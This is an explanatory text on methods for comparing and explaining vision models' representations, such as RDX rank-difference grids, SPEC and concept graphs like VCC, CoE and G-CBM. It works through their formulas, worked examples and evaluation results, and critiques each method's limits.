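RSVC and universal SAEs first describe the models in terms of concepts and then look for differences. Representational Difference Explanations (RDX), which Kondapaneni and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, instead starts with the images on which two models disagree and builds an explanation only for those. It needs no dictionary because it works with the distances between images.

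Both models process the same images, and each produces one activation per image. Raw distances between activations depend on the length and scale of the activations, so RDX replaces them with ranks, which have the same scale in every model. For each image i, it sorts all the other images by their distance from i, separately for model A and model B. The nearest image has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on.

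RDX then compares the two ranks of image j as a neighbour of image i:

dᵢⱼ = tanh(γ × (rankA − rankB) / min(rankA, rankB))

The value is negative if the images are closer in model A and positive if they are closer in model B. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and γ controls how quickly it reaches those limits. An exponential turns the result into an affinity, which will be the weight of an edge in the graph:

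affinityᵢⱼ = exp(−β × dᵢⱼ)

Kondapaneni and colleagues set β to 5 and γ to 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the experiment. With γ = 0.1, two pairs of images whose ranks differ by the same amount come out very differently:

| | Distant pair | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in model A | 500 | 1 |
| Rank in model B | 600 | 101 |
| Difference | −100 | −100 |
| Divided by the smaller rank | −0.2 | −100 |
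| After multiplying by γ and applying tanh | −0.02 | −1.00 |
| Affinity | 1.1 | 148 |

A difference of 100 ranks means little when an image moves from rank 500 to rank 600, because it was not a close neighbour in either model. The same difference means much more when the image is the nearest neighbour in one model and the 101st in the other. With γ = 0.05, the affinities for these two cases are 1.05 and 148, so the choice between the two values of γ hardly matters here. If the two models agree exactly, the affinity is exp(0) = 1.

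Dividing by the smaller rank makes dᵢⱼ depend only on the ratio of the ranks. With γ = 0.1, dᵢⱼ reaches −0.5 when the rank in model B is about 6.5 times the rank in model A. A nearest neighbour reaches this value by dropping to rank 6 or 7, while the 100th neighbour has to drop to about rank 650. Kondapaneni and colleagues call this a locally biased difference function. They also tried subtracting the distances without the division, which did consistently worse on the digit experiments described below.

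The affinities define a similarity graph in which the nodes are images. A heavy edge joins two images that model A places close together but model B does not. Pairs that both models place close together get an ordinary edge, so the graph does not highlight the structure the models share. Swapping A and B gives a different graph, in which the close pair from the table has an affinity of only 0.007. A full comparison therefore needs two runs, one in each direction.

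### From the graph to a few grids

RDX divides the graph by spectral clustering, a standard technique for finding groups with heavy edges inside them and light edges between them. Spectral clustering computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, uses them to give each image a few coordinates, and clusters the images by those coordinates. Image j can be the nearest neighbour of i while i is only the tenth neighbour of j, so a pair can have two different affinities. The usual form of spectral clustering needs one number per pair, so the two affinities must be combined, for example by averaging.

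RDX makes one grid from each cluster. For every image in the cluster, it adds up the k heaviest edges to other images in the same cluster. The grid shows the image with the largest sum and those k neighbours, so a nine-image grid uses k = 8. With eight edges, the sum would be about 1,187 if every edge had the maximum affinity of about 148, and 8 if every pair had the same rank in both models. Kondapaneni and colleagues show three grids per direction for digits and five for other images, to keep the set small enough to study.

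RDX treats each grid as the concept itself, so a grid from the run with model A first means only that model A places those images closer together than model B does.

### Aligning the models first

Two models can contain the same information and still arrange images differently. Suppose a model represents leaves by two numbers, colour and species, and gives colour far more weight. A red leaf from a red maple has the activation (10, 0), a red leaf from a silver maple (10, 1) and a green leaf from a silver maple (0, 1). The nearest neighbour of the red silver-maple leaf is the other red leaf, at a distance of 1, while the leaf of its own species is 10 away. Multiplying the colour value by 0.05 adds no information about species, but it reduces the distance to the green leaf to 0.5, which makes that leaf the nearest neighbour.

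RDX can remove such differences before the comparison. It learns a matrix that transforms one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible, as measured by CKA, a standard score for the similarity of two sets of activations. RDX trains the matrix on 70% of the images and uses the remaining 30% to choose which version to keep. Differences that remain after this step are more likely to reflect information that one model lacks.

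Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two versions of CLIP on photographs of maples, with and without alignment. Without alignment, one cluster contained trees in autumn colours. This cluster disappeared after alignment, which suggests that both models could represent autumn foliage but one gave it less weight. The researchers caution that two different alignments could fit equally well and lead to different grids.

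### Tests with a known difference

The simplest test uses the two saved versions of the network for handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s (94% and 98% accurate), which the NMF grids had not distinguished. RDX compared them on 500 images of each digit. The grids for the weaker version mixed digits, so this version places some unusual 3s, 5s and 8s close together. Each grid for the stronger version contained either difficult 3s or difficult 5s, and none contained 8s.

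To check whether the selection had left out 8s by chance, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each version's activations. The two classifiers agreed on 98% of the 8s but 95% of the 3s and 95% of the 5s, so the versions differ least on 8s.

In further tests, they changed what a network learned and checked whether the grids showed the change. One network learned to label both 4s and 9s as "4", which should make its activations for the two digits more similar. Others were trained on both normal and flipped digits, with either the same label for both versions or separate labels for the flipped ones. Each method produced six grids per comparison, three for each network.

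| Comparison | RDX | K-means grids about the known change | NMF grids about the known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4s and 9s merged, against an unmodified network | Focuses on the change | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 3s and 5s merged, against 4s and 9s merged | Shows both changes | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Horizontally flipped digits with shared labels, against separate labels | Shows flipped and normal 3s, 6s and 9s mixed only with shared labels | Confusing | 2 of 6 |

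The result for digits flipped upside down was similar. RDX showed that the network with shared labels places flipped and normal 6s, 7s and 9s closer together than the network with separate labels does. The grids of images that the network with separate labels places closer together each contained only 3s, only flipped 5s or only flipped 2s.

Changing a label affects thousands of training images, so these differences are large. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested a smaller difference using a concept bottleneck model that gives each bird photograph 112 scores, one for each human-defined trait. They treated the scores as the activation, deleted only the score for "spotted wing", and compared the versions with and without it on 5,000 photographs.

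RDX's grids for the reduced version mixed birds with and without spotted wings, while its grids for the complete version showed mostly birds with spotted wings. A variant of NMF that accepts negative activations produced grids of yellow birds, seabirds and black birds for both versions, which did not make clear which version lacked the trait.

Deleting "yellow back" gave a subtler result. The reduced version's grids mixed birds that had yellow heads and black backs with birds that had black heads and yellow backs. At first sight, however, this version seemed to group colourful birds better than the complete one, and a reader who looked no further would have drawn the wrong conclusion. These grids also need to be read carefully.

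### DINO, CLIP and their successors

With real models, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared DINOv2 with its predecessor, DINO, on four sets of similar ImageNet classes. One set contained 500 photographs each of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. After alignment, DINOv2 had one group for tan gibbons and another for gibbons with white fur on the face, while DINO mixed both with other images. The grids for DINO mostly reflected the setting, such as siamangs on grass, primates behind fences, distant primates among branches and pictures taken through glass.

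These grids suggest that DINO relies more on backgrounds and DINOv2 more on the animals. Kondapaneni and colleagues think DINOv2's better organisation probably contributes to its performance on fine-grained categories. Their figures for these three classes give little support for this, as linear classifiers on the models' activations reached 91.8% for DINO and 92.1% for DINOv2. The small gap is not surprising, because ImageNet puts all gibbons in one class, so telling two kinds apart does not help to identify that class. The gap was larger on mittens, socks and Christmas stockings, with 93.3% for DINO and 96.5% for DINOv2. DINOv2 had groups for horizontal mittens, vertical pairs and children's mittens, while DINO separated Christmas decorations from children posing with them.

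They also compared CLIP with a version trained further on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs labelled by species. Most people cannot identify a maple's species from its leaves, so the dataset's labels are a useful check. In the five grids for the iNaturalist version, 43 of the 45 images belonged to their grid's most common species, compared with only 25 in the five grids for the original CLIP. This result is plausible but not very surprising, since training to tell species apart should have this effect.

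Only some of these differences mattered for classification. One grid for the iNaturalist version showed young, bushy maples near rocks and water. A linear classifier on that version classified 8 of the 9 images correctly, while one on the original CLIP got 4 right. For nine sugar maples, the scores were 7 for the iNaturalist version and 5 for the original. But both classifiers did reasonably well on the grids of red-maple leaves in autumn colours and silver-maple leaves, although only the iNaturalist version grouped these images tightly. A linear classifier needs a boundary that separates the species, which can exist even when the images of each species don't form a compact group.

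Further training on iNaturalist did not improve CLIP's classification of crows and ravens (79.0% for the original and 78.7% for the iNaturalist version), but RDX still found differences between the two models. The original placed images of footprints in mud, sand and snow in a distinct group. The iNaturalist version separated perched crows in towns from flying ones.

### What the binary success rate measures

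Kondapaneni and colleagues compare RDX with other methods using the binary success rate (BSR), the share of image pairs in a grid that are closer together in the model the grid describes than in the other model. If 27 of the 36 pairs in a nine-image grid meet this condition, the BSR is 0.75. Over all the pairs in a collection, the rates for the two directions of comparison add up to 1, apart from ties, so grids of images chosen without regard to the difference between the models should have a BSR of about 0.5 on average.

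RDX had a higher BSR than PCA, NMF, k-means and SAEs on the digits, the bird traits and the large models. Alignment made it harder for the other methods to pick out differences, but RDX did well with and without it.

This advantage is little evidence of how understandable the grids are, because RDX looks for images that are close in one model and far apart in the other, and BSR measures how often it succeeds. The other methods use one model at a time and choose typical images, on which two good models usually agree. Kondapaneni and colleagues also used BSR to choose γ, on one comparison from each group of experiments, although they advise against optimising BSR directly.

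The score also depends on how one measures distance. The paper's text and table labels disagree about which scores belong to which version of RDX in the comparison between the network that merges 3s and 5s and the unmodified one. If the text is right, the standard version scored at least 0.86 in both directions when BSR used ranks, but the same grids scored 0.63 and 0.81 when it used ordinary distances divided by the largest distance in each model.

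A version of RDX that uses those ordinary distances throughout scored well on both forms of BSR. But only one of its three grids for the unmodified network showed cleanly grouped 3s, and the other two were unrelated to the known change. All three grids from the standard version showed 3s. Two methods can therefore have similar scores but differ a good deal in what a reader learns from them.

The experiments with known changes are better evidence because the correct answer does not depend on RDX's own definition of a difference. But the competing methods were at a disadvantage there too, because each could extract only three or five concepts per model, one for each grid it showed, while SAEs in current use have thousands. A larger dictionary might have contained a concept for spotted wings, though the reader would have had to find it. Kondapaneni and colleagues did not compare RDX with RSVC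 or universal SAEs, which also use both models.

### What the grids leave open

RDX has not been tested with human participants, so it is unknown whether people would draw the right conclusion from a difference grid. Visitors to the project page can try to match grids to models, and the page shows that this is hard with NMF, k-means and SAE grids, but Kondapaneni and colleagues report no results from visitors. They had ChatGPT-4o describe the grids for the maples and for the crows and ravens, and judged its descriptions clear and reasonable.

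Readers also still have to guess what the images in a grid have in common. In a grid of siamangs on grass, it could be the grass, the animals' posture or the light. The grid does not show how widespread the difference is, because it contains the nine images with the most extreme affinities whether the cluster has 20 members or 500. Printing the cluster's size and a few less extreme members next to the grid would help, but not with graded concepts such as roundness, which RDX still has to split into separate clusters.

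Memory limits how many images RDX can compare, because its table of distances has one entry for every pair. The largest collection tested had 5,000 images, which require 25 million entries per model. For the 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set, a single table would have 1.6 trillion entries and need about 6.6 terabytes at four bytes each. In practice, the user has to choose a few classes first, and RDX cannot find differences outside them. On 5,000 bird photographs, RDX took 33 seconds, compared with 10 for k-means and 630 for the SAE.

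### Related methods and later uses

*Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) describes SPEC, a method that appeared at almost the same time as RDX. Like RDX, SPEC starts from a table of differences between all pairs of images. It builds this table by subtracting one model's similarities from the other's, then computes the table's eigenvectors. Suppose model A gives three images a similarity of 1 with one another, and model B gives them 0. The table of differences then has zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is 2, and the matching eigenvector gives all three images equal weight, which marks them as a group that exists only in model A.

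SPEC uses the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value to measure how much two models differ overall. Reducing this value during training can also align one model's clusters with another's. One SPEC demonstration compared models on 15,000 pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, three times as many as in the largest RDX experiment.

*Representational Difference Distillation* (Mugisha and Irakiza, 2026) uses RDX's rank differences as a training signal for knowledge distillation, in which a small network, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Every 20 passes through the data, the method compares the two networks on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. It then pulls each image towards one that only the teacher places nearby and pushes it away from images that only the student places nearby. Images on which the networks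 disagree more get more weight.

They changed the formula by lowering β from 5 to 0.8 and adding 1 to the smaller rank before dividing. This reduces the maximum affinity from about 148 to about 2.2, so a few extreme pairs have less influence on the weights.

| Training method | Uses RDX | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the teacher's outputs (KD) | No | 72.93% |
| Matching distances and angles between images (RKD) | No | 71.55% |
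| Contrastive distillation (CRD) | No | 75.45% |
| Contrastive distillation with RDX | Yes | 75.58% |
| Matching outputs, only on the images with the least disagreement | Yes | 59.49% |

The useful comparison is with CRD, because the two methods use the same loss weights and differ only in how they choose and weight the images. The gap of 0.13 percentage points is based on one training run per method, and Mugisha and Irakiza regard the two as equal. So far there is no sign that RDX improves distillation. The poor result in the last row comes from training on only 15% of the images at a time, the ones on which the teacher and student already agreed.

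Their work is more useful for RDX itself. They computed the rank differences a block of rows at a time, which removes the memory limit on this step because the full tables don't have to be stored. The time still grows with the square of the number of images, unless one compares each image with only a random subset of the others. RDX's spectral clustering would also need a version that works without the full graph. Mugisha and Irakiza also reproduced the comparison on 3s, 5s and 8s with the official code. Their replication is not independent, because they work at the same university as two of RDX's creators, whom they thank for guidance.

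In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that models' disagreements about images are at least partly systematic. If they were more or less random, readers could learn little from grids of them. For each ImageNet picture, the researchers found the 50 nearest neighbours in CLIP, in DINOv2 and in a vision transformer trained on labels, and measured the share of one model's neighbours that were also neighbours in the others. They then used a small network to predict this share from the activation of a single model. Its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.71 to 0.75, and at 0.70 to 0.77 for other combinations of models.

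A correlation of that size means that one model's activation accounts for roughly half of the variation in agreement. The prediction is a single number per image, so it doesn't show what the models disagree about. But RDX leaves the choice of images to the user, and the prediction could help by picking out a few thousand on which a comparison is likely to find differences.

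## Drawing concepts and their connections as a graph

The similarity graph in RDX connects images, and readers see only the grids derived from it. Other formats use concepts as nodes, and most show readers the graph itself.

A graph can show relations between concepts as lines, such as where the wheels were in relation to the rest of the vehicle, or whether the network had already combined wheels and asphalt into a single concept at an earlier layer. A bar chart with "wheels 5, asphalt −0.5" lists the concepts side by side and omits these relations. The meaning of a line depends on what its weight measures, which differs a lot between formats.

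### A graph that imitates the classifier

VRX, the visual reasoning explanation framework, is an early example, now mostly of historical interest. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) designed it in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* to explain why a network chose one class and not another. Its nodes are the most important concepts for a class, usually four, which VRX finds with a version of ACE. With only 50 pictures of ambulances, ACE mostly found concepts in the background, so Ge and colleagues first used a heatmap to mask out the parts of the pictures that mattered little for the class.

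To explain a new image, VRX cuts it into segments and matches them to concepts with similar activations. For each candidate class, such as "fire engine" or "ambulance", it builds a graph of that class's concepts. If a concept is missing from the image, VRX keeps its node and fills it with a small constant. Arrows connect every pair of nodes in both directions. Each arrow stores the positions of the two segments and a learned number e, which measures how much one concept depends on the other for that class.

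A graph neural network, which passes information along the arrows, then processes these graphs. Leaving out the positions, each of its layers updates the list of numbers f at node i as follows:

new fᵢ = W₁fᵢ + Σⱼ eⱼᵢW₂fⱼ

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The wheel node, for instance, receives information from the ladder node in proportion to e. Training adjusts the matrices and the values of e until the graph network gives nearly the same class probabilities as the original classifier. The values of e are the same for all images of a class, so VRX uses gradients to calculate how much each node and arrow contributes to the score for a particular image.

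The reader sees the photograph with numbered circles on the concepts and arrows between them. Blue marks a positive contribution, and green, yellow and red mark negative ones. For one photograph of a fire engine, the graph for "fire engine" showed the grill, bumper, wheel, ladder and their arrows in blue, while the graphs for "ambulance" and "school bus" showed mostly negative contributions.

Ge and colleagues tested VRX on 119 images that Xception, a convolutional network, had misclassified. In each image, they replaced the segment that VRX identified as the cause of the error with a better example of the same concept from another image of the correct class. Xception then misclassified only 5 of the images. It still misclassified 117 when they pasted in random patches instead, and 115 when they replaced concepts that VRX had rated as good. These controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary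 edit would have corrected the errors.

However, the test provides little evidence about the arrows. VRX attributed 108 of the errors to both concepts and arrows and 6 to arrows alone, but the edits changed what a segment showed without moving it.

An experiment with toy vehicles gives some evidence that the arrows are accurate. Ge and colleagues trained a network on buses, tanks and other military vehicles, with each class photographed in only one pose. The network classified 50% of the test images correctly when the poses varied, and VRX attributed the errors mostly to the relations between concepts. Adding 450 pictures of the military vehicles in three poses raised the accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose made no difference. These results fit the diagnosis, but the researchers had created the bias themselves, and adding poses would have been the obvious remedy even without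 VRX.

A more basic problem is that the arrows describe the network that imitates the classifier. Two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations, so the arrow from ladder to wheel may not correspond to anything in the original classifier.

### Grouping images by their most important concept

Fel and colleagues proposed the strategic cluster graph in the 2023 paper that described concept extraction as dictionary learning. It is closer to a map than a graph, because each point is an image and no lines connect the points. For every image of a class, they compute how important each NMF concept was for the prediction. They then use UMAP, which turns long lists of numbers into positions on a plane, to place images with similar importances close together. Each point's colour shows which concept was most important, and a few example images illustrate each concept.

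The distance between two points replaces the edge weight and reflects how the network classified the images, not how similar their activations are. In the map for "lemon", Fel and colleagues could trace the misclassification of an orange to the texture of its peel and that of a cathedral roof to its wedge shape.

The map also clarifies average importance. In a class-wide bar chart, a medium-sized bar could mean that a concept matters a little in every image or a great deal in a few. Fel and colleagues therefore report each concept's prevalence, which is how often it is the most important one, and its reliability, which is the network's accuracy on those images. The peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the lemon images. When "a pile of round, yellow objects" was the most important, the network was right only 40% of the time. The concepts other than peel texture share the remaining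 10% of the images, so their reliability scores are based on much less data.

### Tracing concepts from layer to layer

Neither format shows how the network builds a concept from simpler ones. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) maps this process for one class at a time. The term "connectome" comes from neuroscience, where it means a map of the connections in a brain.

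VCC starts with 50 images of the class. It splits each image into segments based on the activations at the last selected layer, then splits those segments further using the activations at the layer before, and so on. In ResNet50, the average segment covers 4% of the image at the first of four layers and 48% at the last. ACE, which segments by colour, produces segments that cover about 2% of the image at every layer. VCC then passes each segment through the network with the rest of the image blanked out, and groups the activations at each layer into clusters with k-means. Each node in the graph is the centre of one of these clusters.

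A line from an earlier concept to a later one shows how often strengthening the first would also strengthen the second. To compute its weight, VCC extends TCAV, which measures how often a concept raises a class score, to pairs of concepts. It gets the earlier concept's vector v as TCAV does, from the concept's segments and random images. For each segment x of the later concept, VCC checks whether a small step along v at the earlier layer would bring the later activation f(x) closer to the later concept's centre q:

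weight = share of segments for which −∇‖f(x) − q‖ · v > 0

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the earlier activation. The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, so it would count the segments that move away from q, but the paper's text describes the version given here.

If the step helps for 36 of the 40 segments of "wheel on the road", the line from "wheel" has a weight of 0.9. Like a TCAV score, the weight measures only how often the step helps. A random direction would have a weight of about 0.5, and VCC drops lines whose weights don't differ significantly from this, so it can keep lines with weights well below 0.5. In ResNet50, the average weight at the first of the four layers was 0.41. By the definition above, many of these early concepts push the activation away from the later concept more often than towards it.

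The graph shows the concepts of each layer, with up to four example segments per concept and darker lines for larger weights. For the class "tow truck" in VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, wheels and asphalt at the eighth layer combine into "wheel on the road" at the ninth. The last layer has two main concepts, the tow truck and its surroundings, and both strongly influence the class. In another network, the last layer separates blue jays from other jays, although its task was only to recognise jays in general.

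Kowal and colleagues also use VCC to study errors. In one case, ResNet50 misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The segments with the wheel and the handlebars were closest to concepts from the VCC for "tricycle", but from the second layer on, the segments with the folding hood and the background were closer to rickshaw concepts. The researchers say this may have caused the error.

The weights were tested by averaging them over all paths from a concept to the class and comparing the result with the sum of the class scores that the concept's segments receive on their own. The two were positively correlated in several networks. This supports the paths as a whole rather than any single line between two hidden concepts. The sum also depends on how many segments a concept has.

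Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) tested such lines more directly in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*. Their Interlayer Concept Graph explains a single image. Its nodes are again cluster centres, but each activation can be a weighted sum of several of them. They compute the lines with integrated gradients, which scales all the earlier concepts up from zero to their actual strength and adds up each one's effect on the later concept along the way. The graph shows each concept with its ten closest examples and marks the regions that caused them.

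They then removed the earlier concepts from ResNet50's activations, starting with the most heavily weighted, and measured how quickly the later concept disappeared. Over 100 images, it disappeared faster with integrated gradients than with other ways of computing the weights, and also returned faster when they added the concepts back. Adding only the concepts with positive weights sometimes made the later concept stronger than it was originally, because the other concepts had been suppressing it. Kim and colleagues describe the method as a way to generate plausible explanations, and don't claim to have formally identified causes.

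Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, object that VCC's concepts don't correspond to the network's components, which makes it hard to locate where a concept arises. Each node in their graph is a single neuron. To measure a connection, they set one neuron to zero and record how much the activation of a neuron in the next layer falls. They warn that a large drop can occur between neurons with unrelated meanings, so they keep a connection only if the two neurons also share enough of their most activating images.

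For a photograph of a scoreboard, their method found 17 circuits, including one for flags and one for a clock. The graph shows each neuron as four crops that strongly activate it, and thicker links mean larger drops.

The second condition makes the circuits easier to name, but it can hide part of the computation. If a network uses a neuron for stripes to recognise something whose top images show no stripes, the method may remove that connection.

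### Turning a circuit into a paragraph

*CoE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the drawing with text. Its method, Chain-of-Explanation, uses the channels of a convolutional network as nodes (a channel is a neuron that has one value at each position). For each image, it selects the channels most relevant to the prediction, about three at each of four layers. Yu and colleagues call this a concept circuit, but its numbers measure how relevant each channel is to the prediction, not how strongly one channel affects the next. A language model infers the links between channels when it writes the explanation.

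To describe a channel, GPT-4o describes each of 15 image patches that represent it in three words, preferably using properties that at least five patches share. The prompt suggests 13 kinds of property, such as colour, texture and object part. Another model merges words with the same meaning, and Yu and colleagues call the remaining descriptions concept atoms. In ResNet152, a channel had about 13 atoms on average at the last of the four layers and 18 at the third. To explain a particular image, a language model uses a caption of it to pick the atom that fits best.

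The counts also give a polysemanticity score, the concept polysemanticity entropy (CPE). Fifteen patches with three words each make 45 labels, and the score is

pᵢ = countᵢ / (45 + padding)

CPE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log(number of atoms)

A score of 1 means that all atoms are equally common, and lower scores mean that a few atoms dominate. Without padding, a very uniform channel could get the worst possible score. If GPT-4o described all 15 patches as "koala, grey, fur", for example, the three atoms would be equally common and the score would be 1. Yu and colleagues therefore add artificial atoms, each with a count of 1, until there are at least 15 atoms in total. Here they would add 12, which lowers the score to 0.70.

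Suppose a channel has eight patches labelled "snow, skis, white" and seven labelled "dog, fur, brown". It would score 0.85, which is correctly higher than the koala channel's 0.70. But 0.70 is still high, given that the real channels ranged from about 0.5 to 1. The score rises both when a channel responds to unrelated patterns and when similar images share several properties, although these are different problems for a reader.

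In 75% of 300 pairs of channels, people agreed with the score on which channel was more polysemantic. However, they were instructed to choose the channel with more common concepts, under much the same rules as in GPT-4o's prompt. The result therefore shows that the automatic counting works reasonably well, but not that the score predicts how confused a reader would be.

People rated the written explanations 5.04 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, and GPT-4o rated them 5.06. Without the step that picks the atom to fit the caption, the average ratings fell to 3.34 and 3.25.

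This improvement is a reason for caution because the published examples give the same channel very different names. Channel 985 at the third layer is named "fish" in a photograph of a tench, "texture" in one of a stone wall, "display" in one of a space shuttle and "grid" in one of piglets behind a wire fence. Each name seems reasonable alone, but a reader who sees only one explanation can't tell how much the channel's name changes between images.

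The language model that writes the paragraph also receives the caption and the correct label, so it could describe the picture sensibly even if the circuit provided little information. Yu and colleagues did not evaluate faithfulness because they take their circuits from established methods. Using those methods may justify the choice of channels, but it doesn't show that the words attached to the channels are faithful.

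### Classifying images through a graph of concepts

The graph is part of the classifier in G-CBM, the graph-based concept bottleneck model by Hossain and colleagues. An existing network supplies activations for image patches, and a graph network computes the class from concept nodes. The explanation therefore describes the model that makes the prediction, whereas VRX explains a separate model that imitates the classifier.

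Hossain and colleagues first use NMF to extract between 6 and 16 concept vectors from patches of the training images, and then keep these vectors fixed. To classify a new image, G-CBM cuts it into overlapping patches of 70 × 70 pixels and computes an activation aⱼ for each patch j. It then projects each patch onto the dictionary V, as CRAFT does:

uⱼ = the non-negative u that minimises ‖aⱼ − uV‖²

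A threshold τ removes weak coefficients:

ũⱼₖ = uⱼₖ if uⱼₖ ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Each concept k has one node. Its features are an average of the patch activations, weighted by the remaining coefficients:

hₖ = GELU((1/n) Σⱼ ũⱼₖaⱼ)

Here n is the number of patches, and the GELU function leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged. A concept is active in an image if at least one of its coefficients passes the threshold.

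For example, suppose the concept vectors are (1, 0) for wheels and (0, 1) for road, and an image has two patches with the activations (3, 0.2) and (1, 2). With τ = 0.5, the road coefficient of 0.2 in the first patch drops out. Before GELU, the wheel node is then (3 × (3, 0.2) + 1 × (1, 2)) / 2 = (5, 1.3), and the road node is 2 × (1, 2) / 2 = (1, 2). The road node also has a wheel component because G-CBM adds up whole patch activations, not just the part that belongs to the concept, so the node's importance can't be credited to the road alone.

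A graph attention network then lets every node take in information from all the nodes. For nodes k and l, it computes

eₖₗ = LeakyReLU(q · [Whₖ, Whₗ])

αₖₗ = exp(eₖₗ) / Σₘ exp(eₖₘ)

The matrix W and the vector q are learned, the square brackets join two lists into one, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers. The attention weights αₖₗ are the edge weights of the graph, and those for each node k add up to 1. If a node has the scores 2, 1 and 0 for three nodes, the attention weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The node's new features are

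new hₖ = Σₗ αₖₗWhₗ

followed by a normalisation and another nonlinear function. G-CBM does this with four or six separate sets of W and q and averages the results. It then averages over all the nodes, and a final linear layer gives the class probabilities.

The importance of concept k is the sum of the absolute gradients of the predicted class's probability with respect to the node's features:

Sₖ = ‖∂ŷ / ∂hₖ‖₁

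Because the gradients are absolute values, a concept that lowers the probability gets the same importance as one that raises it by the same amount.

A G-CBM explanation shows the three most important concepts, with boxes marking where they occur in the image, a bar for each one's importance, and a few example patches. For one melanoma, Hossain and colleagues describe the concepts as "pigment-pattern-like", "lesion-boundary-like" and "dark-lesion-like", names they added after training. The explanation doesn't show the attention weights, so the reader never sees the lines of the graph.

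### How well G-CBM classifies

Hossain and colleagues tested G-CBM on four two-class problems. Three involve telling melanomas from moles, and the fourth involves telling ambulances from recreational vehicles in ImageNet. The table gives the AUC for ResNet-50. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other, so random guessing would score 0.5.

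| Dataset | Images | ResNet-50 alone | G-CBM | Linear layer instead of the graph network | Active concepts in G-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | about 7,000 | 0.891 | 0.923 | 0.850 | 3.8 of 9 |
| PH2 | 200 | 0.903 | 0.960 | 0.887 | 2.0 of 10 |
| Derm7pt | 827 | 0.828 | 0.868 | 0.810 | 9.0 of 12 |
| ImageNet subset | 2,943 | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.971 | 6.4 of 8 |

G-CBM's AUC was on average 3.7% higher than ResNet-50's in relative terms. The PH2 result is the most striking because the model needed only two of its ten concepts per image. But the test sets contained only 15% of the images, or 30 images for PH2. The AUC of ResNet-50 alone on PH2 had a standard deviation of 0.096 over three runs, which is larger than G-CBM's gain of 0.057.

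The improvement also depends on the network that supplies the activations. By the same calculation, G-CBM made almost no difference on average with DenseNet-201 (−0.2%) and did worse with MobileNet-V2 (−3.9%). On its own, MobileNet-V2 reached 0.901 on Derm7pt, higher than any version of G-CBM. The results suggest that a classifier can use only a few concepts without losing much accuracy, but not that the graph generally improves accuracy.

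The threshold makes the explanations shorter, usually with little loss in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. On PH2, raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of active concepts from ten to two, and F1 rose from 0.887 to 0.925. On the ImageNet subset, F1 fell from 0.944 to 0.935.

Replacing the graph network with a linear layer lowered the AUC on all four datasets, as the table shows. A small nonlinear network without a graph did only slightly better than the linear layer, with AUCs between 0.810 and 0.977. The graph network therefore improves accuracy, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its attention weights. That would require testing the same network with all attention weights equal.

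### Why attention weights are a poor explanation

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether the importance scores are faithful. They set the nodes to zero one at a time, starting with the most important, and compared this with zeroing them in random order. They also did the reverse, starting with the nodes at zero and restoring them. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should deteriorate quickly as nodes are zeroed and recover quickly as they are restored.

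| Dataset | Deletion by importance (lower is better) | Random deletion | Insertion by importance (higher is better) | Random insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.767 | 0.872 | 0.922 | 0.871 |
| PH2 | 0.742 | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.868 |
| Derm7pt | 0.611 | 0.770 | 0.861 | 0.766 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.706 | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.863 |

The numbers are areas under the deletion and insertion curves. Ranking concepts by importance worked better than a random order on every dataset, so the scores contain some information. But a random order is easy to beat when few concepts are active. On PH2, about eight of the ten nodes are already zero, so the first random deletion changes nothing about 80% of the time. Shuffling only the active concepts would be a harder test.

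The test also covers only the nodes. Hossain and colleagues say the edges capture dependencies between concepts, but they don't report changing an attention weight to see whether the prediction changes. Kim and colleagues' deletion test for the lines between layers could serve as a template for such a test.

The formulas also show why a large attention weight need not matter. Suppose a node's attention scores are 0 for itself, 0 for another active concept and 1 for a concept absent from the image. The attention weights are then 21%, 21% and 58%. The absent concept has the largest weight, but its features are all zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. A reader who saw these weights drawn as lines would think the absent concept had the strongest influence. Attention weights are also always positive, so they can't show that one concept counts against another.

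The importance scores have a similar weakness. Gradients measure how the output would change if a node's features changed, so a node with no evidence in the image can still get a high score. Hossain and colleagues rank all the nodes and keep the top three. If only two concepts are active, as is typical on PH2, at least one of the three is absent from the image.

### What the lines clear up and what the nodes leave open

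A weighted sum of concepts doesn't show whether wheels and asphalt influenced the class separately or together, as "wheel on the road". VCC addresses this, as does the graph by Kim and colleagues, whose connections are supported by fairly good evidence. VRX's arrows add information about position, which a list of concepts lacks.

Lines can sometimes also help readers interpret a node. In Kim and colleagues' graph for the house finch, a bird with red plumage, the concept "red" at an early layer is important for the class even though grey backgrounds take up most of the pictures. The reader can see from the line that the small red area matters. This is a single example, and it works only if the reader has already interpreted "red" correctly.

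The reader usually still has to work out what a node means from a few examples. G-CBM illustrates each concept with the patches with the largest coefficients, and Kwon and colleagues choose their four crops from the ten most activating images. Both therefore still rely on maximum sampling, with even fewer images than in an ordinary grid.

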